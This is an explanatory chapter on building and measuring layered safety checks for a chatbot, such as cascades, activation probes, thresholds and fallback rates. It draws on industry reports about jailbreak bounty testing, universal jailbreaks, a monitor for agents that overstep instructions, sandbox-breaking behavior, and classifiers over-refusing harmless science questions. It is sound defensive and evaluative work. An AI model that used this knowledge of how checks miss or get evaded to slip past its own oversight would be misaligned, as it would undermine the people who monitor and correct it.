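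A longer buffer avoids part of the problem, because the system can rewrite text that nobody has seen. *CARE* (2025) presents a method that monitors the answer, goes back when it finds a problem, and has the model write a short criticism of its own text before continuing. The Qwen Team combined this method with its streaming classifier, using a buffer of 40 tokens and at most five retries. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, a small model's share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judging model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. Quality ratings also rose. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or about 0.9 seconds at 80 tokens a second.

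One judge still rated 14% of the answers unsafe, while the other rated 4% unsafe. A 40-token buffer also limits how far back the system can go, so the user will already have seen a fault that began two paragraphs earlier.

### When to stop trying

Every new draft gives a harmful answer another chance to slip past the check. Suppose the check misses 8% of harmful drafts (an invented figure), the model writes a harmful draft every time, and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one of n drafts gets through is

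1 − 0.92ⁿ

With a single draft, the chance of a miss is 8%. One repair raises it to 15%, and five raise it to 39%. Real misses are not fully independent, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a model that is told which phrase failed may reword the same content more mildly. Repair is therefore a poor choice when the request itself is harmful, such as one for a forged doctor's note.

In an emergency, rewriting the answer takes time the customer may not have. A second 400-token draft would bring the wait to more than ten seconds, while the prepared message with the emergency line is ready at once. Rewriting also doesn't help when the leaflet doesn't contain the answer, because the new draft would be another guess.

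For the pharmacy, one repair is a sensible limit, and only for faults that the model can plausibly fix:

| What the check finds | Repair | If there is no repair, or it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A missing field or an impossible date | Once, quoting the exact error | Open the refill form |
| A claim that the leaflet doesn't support | Once, if the leaflet covers the question | Pass to the pharmacist |
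| Another customer's personal data | None | Remove the data with ordinary software and alert staff |
| An amount of medicine that causes harm | None | Send the prepared emergency message |
| Help with obtaining medicine by deception | None | Refuse, and explain how to get a valid prescription |

The repaired answer has to pass every check again, including the ones the first draft passed. A model that deletes an unsupported sentence about drowsiness may also delete the warning about driving, and a safety classifier would not flag what is left. The software must also hold back any action until the final version passes, or it could order the same refill twice, once for the draft and once for the repaired answer.

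## Combining cheap and expensive checks

The most accurate check the pharmacy chain could buy is probably also the most expensive, and nearly every message it would screen is harmless. A *cascade* avoids most of this cost by running a cheap check on every message and sending only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check, which makes the decision.

### What a cascade costs

If the first check costs c1 per message, the second costs c2, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per message is

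c1 + e × c2

Suppose the pharmacy's first check uses 0.1% of the computing power that the model uses to write an answer, the second uses 20%, and the first passes 5% of messages to the second (all invented figures). Together, the checks use an average of 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1% of the answer's computing power per message. Running the second check on every message would use 20%, about eighteen times as much.

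Escalated messages account for almost all of the 1.1%. Halving the first check's contribution would lower the total by only 0.05 percentage points, while escalating 4% of messages instead of 5% would lower it by 0.2.

When the first check itself uses a lot of compute, it can account for most of the cascade's total. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built such a cascade for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first check used about a third as much compute as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second check on all traffic, and the first check accounted for 77% of that. The researchers' next step was to find a first check that used much less compute.

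### Blocking when both checks fire, or when either does

The second check in a cascade receives only the messages that the first one flags. Suppose the pharmacy's first check catches 98% of harmful messages and its second catches 95% of those it receives. The cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. Of the pharmacy's 100 harmful messages a day, about two get past the first check and five more get past the second. The first check should therefore have a low threshold, since flagging a harmless message uses only some computing power.

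A cascade blocks a message only when both checks flag it. The chain could instead block whenever either check fires. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and the second wrongly flags 1%. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, a day's 100,000 messages come out as follows:

| Rule | Harmful messages caught, out of 100 | Harmless messages blocked, out of 99,900 | Average cost |
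|---|---|---|---|
| Second check alone | 95 | 999 | 20% |
| Both must fire (a cascade) | 93 | 50 | 1.1% |
| Either may fire | Almost 100 | 5,944 | 19.1% |

Blocking a message when either check fires saves hardly any computing power, because the second check must still process the 95% of messages that the first one passes. It also blocks nearly 6,000 harmless messages a day. That could be the right rule for possible overdoses, where the chain accepts a wide safety margin. For obtaining medicine by deception, the chain should require both checks to fire before blocking a message.

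### When the checks make the same mistakes

These multiplications are right only if the checks make mistakes independently. Two text classifiers trained on similar examples often misclassify the same messages, such as a harmless question full of words about overdoses. In the worst case, the first check also flags every harmless message that the second wrongly flags. The cascade then blocks 999 harmless messages a day instead of 50, the same number the second check would block alone.

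Overlapping misses make blocking when either check fires less effective. If the second check misses every harmful message that the first one misses, this rule catches 98 of the 100 instead of almost all of them. The cascade catches 95, slightly more than the 93 calculated by multiplication, because the first check lets through only harmful messages that the second would have missed anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how many harmful examples in a deliberately difficult test set the monitoring system caught from the prompt, from the generated answer, and overall. The figures suggest a large overlap between the examples caught from the prompt and those caught from the answer.

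| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Expected overall if misses were independent | Actual overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

The expected figure for biology is 1 − (0.123 × 0.103), where 0.123 and 0.103 are the two miss rates. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check gained less than one percentage point. OpenAI does not state that all three figures come from the same examples, so the comparison is approximate. The company does try to make its safeguards fail differently by training the main model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards".

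### Why Anthropic judges the question and answer together

In the 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the answer without the question. The system stopped most jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a public challenge found one *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

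Further testing showed that the system was weak against harm that appears only when the request and the answer are read together. A pharmacy chatbot could have the same problem even when nobody is attacking it. A single number is a harmless reply on its own, but not when the customer has just asked how many tablets would kill someone.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the user's message first and then each new batch of the answer in context, reusing its earlier computation as Qwen3Guard's streaming version does. They found that their existing input classifier did this job well without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new arrangement used 50% more compute.

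The researchers then built the cascade with the 10% escalation rate, using exchange classifiers for both stages. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks saved from internal testing. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from a newer, more efficient classifier in the second stage, which would have cut compute threefold on its own. The cascade design contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

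### How a linear probe works

To make the first stage cheaper still, the researchers used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while processing a token. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds only one weighted sum:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and z_t is the raw score. The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t)), so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

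A single word can produce a misleading spike. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose the pharmacy's model is explaining a leaflet, and the word "overdose" gets a raw score of 10 after fifteen tokens that each scored −3 (invented figures). Without smoothing, the probability of harm at that word would be above 0.999. The average of the 16 scores is −2.2, which gives a probability of about 0.10. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, mixing each new score into the previous result, so it only has to store one number.

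The training labels covered whole exchanges, so they marked even the innocent opening of a harmful answer as harmful, the problem that Kavumba and colleagues point out. Cunningham and colleagues reduced it by giving each token its own weight in the training loss:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j / τ)

With τ set to 1, a token with a smoothed score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, a token wrongly given a high score dominates the loss. This weighting suits a streaming check, because one flag stops the rest of the answer.

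The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved attempts to get information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It let fewer attacks through than the cascade's first-stage classifier and nearly matched the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and they worked best together. The probe did better with activations from every layer than from only some, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the every-layer version. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, and because the test used saved attacks, attackers had no chance to adapt them to get past the probe.

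The pharmacy chain can't access its rented model's activations, so it could use a small text classifier as its first stage instead, which would cost somewhat more.

### Combining the two scores

The final system, which Anthropic tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.
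3. The system combines the two raw scores, and the result determines whether it blocks the exchange:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If, for example, the probe's score is 2.0 and the classifier's is −1.0, the combined score is 0.65, or a probability of about 0.66. The classifier lowers the probe's estimate of 0.88 but doesn't override it. A simple cascade would use only the classifier's verdict after escalation. Combining the scores lets strong evidence from either check outweigh mild doubt from the other, but the classifier still can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe never escalates.

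In earlier experiments on the saved attacks, the researchers tried different weights for each pair of checks and kept those that let the fewest attacks through. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights were close to the best. The researchers chose and evaluated the weights on the same data, so the reported gains are probably slightly too large. The paper does not explain why the production system uses 0.55 and 0.45.

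Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than a pair of text classifiers did, although the probe adds almost no computation. Their scores also agreed less closely than the two text classifiers' scores did. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Both kinds of check learned from largely the same examples, so the probe differs mainly in what it reads.

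### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would make the protected model answer eight questions about such weapons. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the model answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused |
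|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone and 8 times less than the cascade of two classifiers. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system published in 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

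The evidence on security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of them found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four systems because it had the fewest vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. But at the rate for separate classifiers, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced only about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give one or none about one time in nine. At the rate for the cascade of two classifiers, they would have produced about 1.7, so the tests can't show that the final system is harder to break than that cascade. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

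Bounty hunters may also miss what better-equipped experts can find. None of them found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions despite the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a flag rate shows

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a *shadow deployment* that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new check runs on real traffic alongside the existing system so that developers can see what it would do. Anthropic compares the rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, a fall of 87%. The drop is much smaller when compared with Anthropic's later version of separate classifiers, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

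Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. It therefore includes justified refusals:

flag rate = harmful queries flagged + harmless queries flagged, both as shares of all traffic

The system would flag about 500 of every million queries. If 400 of those were harmful, 100 would be false positives, and if only 50 were harmful, 450 would be. The flag rate alone shows only that false positives made up no more than 0.05% of traffic.

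A low flag rate can mean that a check is missing harmful messages. In the invented pharmacy example, 100 of the 100,000 daily messages are harmful. A check that flagged 0.05% of all messages would flag only 50, so it would miss at least half of the harmful ones.

### Layered checks in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic based the cybersecurity check for Claude Fable 5 on the same design. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a trained language model, and the decision combines the results of both. Anthropic trained this check on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks involving tool use, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

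In one test of Fable 5's ability to exploit known browser flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Safeguards can therefore have a high detection rate and still respond late. A late response may be acceptable if an attacker needs hundreds of steps, but a pharmacy's chatbot could do harm in its first reply.

According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, match Fable 5's except that they allow users to look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 later adopted the same rule. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's safeguards catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's and block significantly less defensive work. For one of these comparisons, the company drew its sample of real traffic from its monitoring probes. Such a sample is useful for studying unnecessary blocks, but it leaves out any harmful requests that the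 probes missed.

For all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to detect conversations about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, whether or not they seem harmful. The system escalates these to a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies the answer using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol and Terra have extra topic classifiers that read activations. OpenAI applies the "either" rule to escalation, so a flag from any one of them sends the conversation to the reasoner but doesn't block the answer.

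Screening by topic works when few users discuss the topic. At the pharmacy, escalating every message about medicines might send 80% of traffic to the second stage. With the invented costs used earlier, the average cost would rise from 1.1% to 0.1% + 0.80 × 20% = 16.1%. So the pharmacy's first stage has to screen for signs of harm instead, as Anthropic's probe does.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer then continues or stops. A false alarm at the first stage makes the user wait briefly instead of losing the answer. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, which adds work for each new model.

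GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, keeps this arrangement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an additional monitor for agents that exceed their user's instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs while the agent is working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitor covers all tool use in Astra's public deployment "with significant compute cost". A cascade would use less compute, but its first stage would have to detect misconduct that may be visible only in the reasoning.

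OpenAI also strengthened the model's own refusals. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately intended. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found such a trade-off when it tested the model on biology. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the checks, so they don't show which layer caused the change.

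The published tests also don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's design is harder to break. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, but its testers could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact policy, which real attackers cannot. With Fable 5, testers needed a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions and about two more days to get some longer tasks partly done. They had not yet completed a long task reliably when the model launched. The institute warned against using these times to compare the two companies' safeguards.

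## Setting thresholds and measuring mistakes

Somebody has to choose the threshold at which each check in the pharmacy's system acts, whether the check runs alone or in a cascade. To choose well, the pharmacy chain needs to know how often the check is wrong at each setting.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The earlier calculations assumed 100 harmful messages a day. Suppose a closer look at the records finds 200 among the 100,000 messages, a base rate of 0.2%. (All the pharmacy's figures in this section are invented.) The chain tries a check with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless messages.

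| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **Harmless** | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| **Total** | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the check's 1,188 flags are right, a precision of 16%, yet the check classifies 99% of all messages correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a check that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the calculation is

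precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If the chain cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the check flags about 100 harmless messages a day and precision rises to 66%. Raising recall from 95% to 100% instead would lift precision only from 16.0% to 16.7%. When harmful messages are rare, how far staff can trust a flag depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

Published tests often hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful text than real traffic does. On a test like ECHO's, where about half the queries were unsafe, the pharmacy's check would have a precision of 99%.

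### From messages to conversations

Customers experience whole conversations, which give the check several chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the share of ten-message conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For a conversation of 100 messages, such as a long session with a programming assistant, the share is 39%.

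In practice, false alarms cluster in the same conversations, because a customer whose question about a medicine is wrongly flagged will probably ask another like it. If all the false alarms fell in as few conversations as possible, only 0.5% of ten-message conversations would be affected, but the chatbot would be useless in those. The chain should therefore record the share of messages flagged, the share of conversations with at least one flag, and the number of flags in each affected conversation.

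### Collecting test messages

The chain needs three sets of labelled messages. The harmful set measures recall, so it should include indirect and misspelled requests as well as obvious ones. The harmless set measures false positives and should come mainly from real traffic, since staff tend to invent tidier questions than customers write. The borderline set comes from the policy's examples of similar requests that fall inside and outside each category. Two people should label each borderline message separately. If they often disagree about a rule, the chain should rewrite the rule before concluding that the check is at fault.

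Results need to be measured separately for each language. Suppose 5% of customers write in Polish, and the check catches 60% of harmful messages in Polish and 97% in English. Its overall recall is still about 95%. Chu and colleagues' results for Taiwanese users give reason to expect such gaps.

The chain should also split each set in half, using one half to choose thresholds and the other to measure errors, because a threshold will look better on the messages used to choose it than on new ones.

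### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the check catches all 300 messages in the harmful half that the chain kept for measurement. Its true miss rate could still be close to 1%. If the check misses a share m of harmful messages, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent tests is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

A check that misses 1% of harmful messages still has about a 5% chance of catching every one in a test of 300. If a test of n harmful messages produces no misses, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 3/n. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, the chain would have to catch about 3,000 harmful messages in a row.

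The calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble the harmful messages customers will send. If staff wrote 300 variations on ten ideas, the test provides much less evidence than 300 separate cases would.

### Choosing a threshold for each category

The chain next has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Two of the categories in its policy are obtaining medicine by deception and possible overdoses. This simplified example assumes that each category has 40 harmful messages a day and that the check performs equally well on both. The chain gives a false positive a weight of 1, a missed deception a weight of 50 and a missed overdose a weight of 1,000.

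| Threshold | Harmful messages missed per day | Harmless messages flagged per day | Daily cost for deception | Daily cost for overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 200 | 400 | 4,200 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 20 | 620 | 12,020 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.70 for deception and 0.50 for overdoses.

In this table, a threshold of 0.70 is the best choice as long as a missed forgery is between about 23 and 400 times as bad as an unfair refusal. The chain therefore doesn't need to know whether the ratio is exactly 50, which nobody can say. If the managers' estimates all fall in that range, they don't have to agree on a single number.

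Staff time may set another limit. If a pharmacist spends 90 seconds on each false alarm about an overdose, 1,000 false alarms a day take 25 hours. If a chain can't provide those hours, real emergencies would wait behind false ones. The chain would do better to show the emergency number at a score of 0.50 and call the pharmacist only at a higher score. A category can have a separate threshold for each action, as self-harm did in the opening example.

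### Running the check silently

A test set can't show how many messages the check will flag on a typical day. Very low error rates are also hard to measure this way. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, a set of 5,000 harmless messages would produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to distinguish 0.02% from 0.05%.

The chain can get the missing numbers from a silent trial on live traffic, like the shadow deployment that Anthropic ran for its classifiers. The software should save each score as well as each decision, so the chain can work out the results for any threshold without repeating the trial. The trial should run for several weeks, and the chain should repeat it when the questions change, because a trial in January, for example, won't include many questions about hay fever.

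Even during the trial, the chain should send flags for possible overdoses to the pharmacist immediately. If staff read them the next morning, they may find a customer who needed an ambulance the night before.

A silent trial also can't show how people react to a block. Some customers would rephrase an innocent question and get an answer, while others would leave. The chain can find out by first turning the check on for a small share of customers.

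### Reading what the check flagged and what it passed

The trial produces a flag rate, but staff have to read the flagged messages to learn which flags were right. If they read 200 randomly chosen flagged messages and find that 32 are harmful, they can estimate precision at 16%, give or take about 5 percentage points.

Misses are much harder to find. In the first example, the check passed 98,812 messages, of which 10 were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. Staff should therefore read more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 messages fall in that band, and staff find two harmful ones among the 500 they read. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of eight misses in the band.

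That leaves nearly 97,000 messages with low scores. If staff read 500 of these and find nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be up to 0.6% by the 3/n rule, or about 580 messages a day. Measuring recall this way would take an enormous amount of reading, so the chain needs other evidence. Pharmacists can report emergencies that the chatbot treated as routine, and a slower guard model can search the day's passed messages for possible misses. The slower model will find fewer misses if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

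### Fable 5's average and the people behind it

A single rate can give little information about how often a safety check flags messages. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's apps, a fallback meant that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. If sessions had ten messages each and flags were independent, flagging about 0.5% of messages would be enough to produce that figure.

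But the flags were not spread evenly. Anthropic had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back. In an invented example, if 4% of sessions concerned biology, and the checks interrupted 95% of those and 1% of the rest, they would interrupt about 4.8% of sessions overall. That fits Anthropic's statement, even though the checks would interrupt nearly all of a biologist's sessions.

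*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports this kind of variation in results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more science than most people's conversations do, so they don't estimate the rate for a typical user either.

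*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, and a test for it uses only requests that a system should answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned study from before the August changes, applied this method to 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's checks blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 through the same software, which suggests that Fable 5's classifiers caused the blocks.

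| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The checks blocked all 15 school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The study emphasises that they blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions on each, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The evidence that they blocked most school biology is much stronger, because if the true rate were 82%, they would block all 15 questions only about 5% of the time.

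The zero for computer security is weaker evidence, because by the same reasoning the true rate could be as high as 18%. It also contrasts with Vals AI's near-total refusals in cybersecurity. The exam questions ask about concepts, and the study suggests that the cybersecurity classifier may react mainly to code and practical tasks.

The study's design would suit the pharmacy. It compares three kinds of question: plainly innocent ones, innocent ones close to a forbidden subject, and ones on subjects the checks target. If the pharmacy's check flagged questions about opening hours, the whole check would be badly set. If it flagged only questions about packet limits, the chain would know which rule and training examples to examine.

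An over-refusal test of the model alone does not count harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flag. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes such a test of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but requests to Fable 5.1 also go through its classifiers.

### How blocks distort benchmark scores

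Safety checks can also lower a model's score on tests unrelated to safety. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's checks blocked, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second on Vals AI's list. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as wrong, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

Only the scoring changed between these two figures. The 37.6-percentage-point difference comes from questions that the checks refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. On Vals AI's overall index, the same scoring change lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw just the index would have missed the problem in science.

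The higher score is closer to what someone using Anthropic's own apps would get, since those apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. The lower score is what a developer would get through Anthropic's API without turning on the retry. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability to answer science questions.

Testers can easily lower a model's score by accident if they count refusals as failures. According to *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, a refused task is normally scored zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. Inspect can instead stop with an error when a model refuses, or retry the task on another model and record which model answered.

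The retry makes false positives harder to study. When the second model answers, Anthropic's service doesn't report which category of rule the first request triggered. Inspect also counts a fallback when a later turn goes straight to the second model because an earlier turn fell back to it, which is called *sticky routing*. One mistaken flag can therefore produce many recorded fallbacks. To count the classifier's decisions, testers have to exclude turns that no model declined.

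Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the September 2026 version, allows a more direct comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Since the underlying model is the same, the gap is a rough estimate of how much Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards lowered its score, although some of it may be chance.

The same announcement shows that versions can be hard to compare. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 zero on every task that its safeguards interrupted, so the improvement may come partly from fewer interruptions, or from interruptions that lowered the score less. A pharmacy that compares two chatbots should report the share of questions blocked next to each score. It should also report the date, because a supplier can adjust its checks without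 renaming the model.

### Reading a fall in the fallback rate

Since launch, Anthropic has reported three large reductions in how often Fable's checks intervene.

| Date in 2026 | Reported reduction | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| August | About 85% | Biology fallbacks in tests across Anthropic's products |
| September, with Fable 5.1 | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
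| November, with Fable 5.2 | 55% | Requests blocked in early tests |

The November figure comes from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reports Anthropic's position that the new safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and that approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

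Multiplying these reductions together would be wrong because they measure different things. The decline also wasn't continuous, since the classifier Anthropic added for the July relaunch increased false alarms in routine coding.

A fallback rate counts both correct and mistaken flags, as the flag rates for Constitutional Classifiers++ did. A drop in the rate can therefore mean that the check makes fewer false alarms, misses more harmful requests, or uses different rules. Suppose the old biology classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks and the new one produces 150 on the same requests. If the new classifier catches everything its rules cover, at least 850 of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But a less sensitive classifier could produce the same drop. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research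 content, but this doesn't establish how often it misses such content.

The September figure is harder to interpret because the rules changed. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Blocking many of those requests was correct under the old rule but would be a false positive under the new one. Anthropic also describes the 60% drop both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions per session. Both would have fallen by 60% only if correct blocks had also fallen by 60%.

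Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback after the August change. A vaccine researcher would call such a block a mistake, but it is correct under Anthropic's policy, so any published false-positive rate depends on who wrote the labels.

User complaints reveal problems that an average hides, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had set off the checks and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. After the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Complaints and the fallback rate can also fall without any improvement in the check if the people it blocks most often use the model less. Joseph Perla told Axios about users who hoped to do this.

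Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a test that avoids some of these problems. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out sessions that were purely defensive. It then measured how many of these each newer system would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Because the sessions came from other models, people who had given up on Fable could still appear in the sample. The result depends on the language model's judgement, so a person should check a sample of its labels.

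The pharmacy can do something similar by running every new version of a check on the same set of reviewed messages. When the policy changes, staff should relabel the messages and score both the old and new versions against the new labels. They can then tell how much of an improvement comes from the classifier and how much from the rules.

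## Deciding what the user is told when a check fires

In the pharmacy chain's invented trial, 998 of the 1,188 messages the check flagged were harmless, so most customers who see a refusal will have asked for nothing wrong. The few who are in danger need more than a refusal. The chain has to write replies that suit both groups, usually without knowing which group a customer is in.

### Six possible replies

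The chain can choose among six kinds of reply, and one message can combine several of them.

| Reply | When it fits | For "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | The customer's answer would change what happens next | Ask whether anyone has taken tablets, but give the emergency contacts in the same message |
| Give a partial or general answer | Part of the answer is safe and useful on its own | Explain the danger and point to the packet's daily limit, without a toxic amount |
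| Refuse with a reason | No part is safe, or the customer can correct something | Too little on its own, because someone may need urgent help |
| Refuse without a reason | The customer keeps sending a request that the chatbot has already explained it won't fulfil | Wrong |
| Show emergency help | Someone may be in danger | Always include it |
| Pass to a person | The case needs judgement or an identity check | Offer the pharmacist, and connect at once if anyone has taken tablets |

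A clarifying question is useful here because the frightened parent, the person at risk and the nursing student would answer it differently. But a person thinking of suicide may claim to be a student or never reply, so the chatbot can't hold back the emergency contacts until it gets an answer. With British phone numbers, the first reply could be:

> Has anyone taken more than the packet allows? If so, call 999 or go to A&E now, even if they feel well, because liver damage can start before symptoms appear. If you're thinking of harming yourself, you can call Samaritans on 116 123 at any time. I can't say here how many tablets are dangerous, but the daily limit is on the packet. I can also connect you to our pharmacist.

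If the customer writes back that the question is for an exam, the chatbot can explain more, but it still leaves out the number:

> In an overdose, the liver can't safely clear all the paracetamol, and a toxic by-product builds up and damages liver cells. Treatment works best early, so hospitals treat people even if they still feel well. I don't say how much is toxic in this chat, but our pharmacist can go through the topic with you.

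### How people react to refusals

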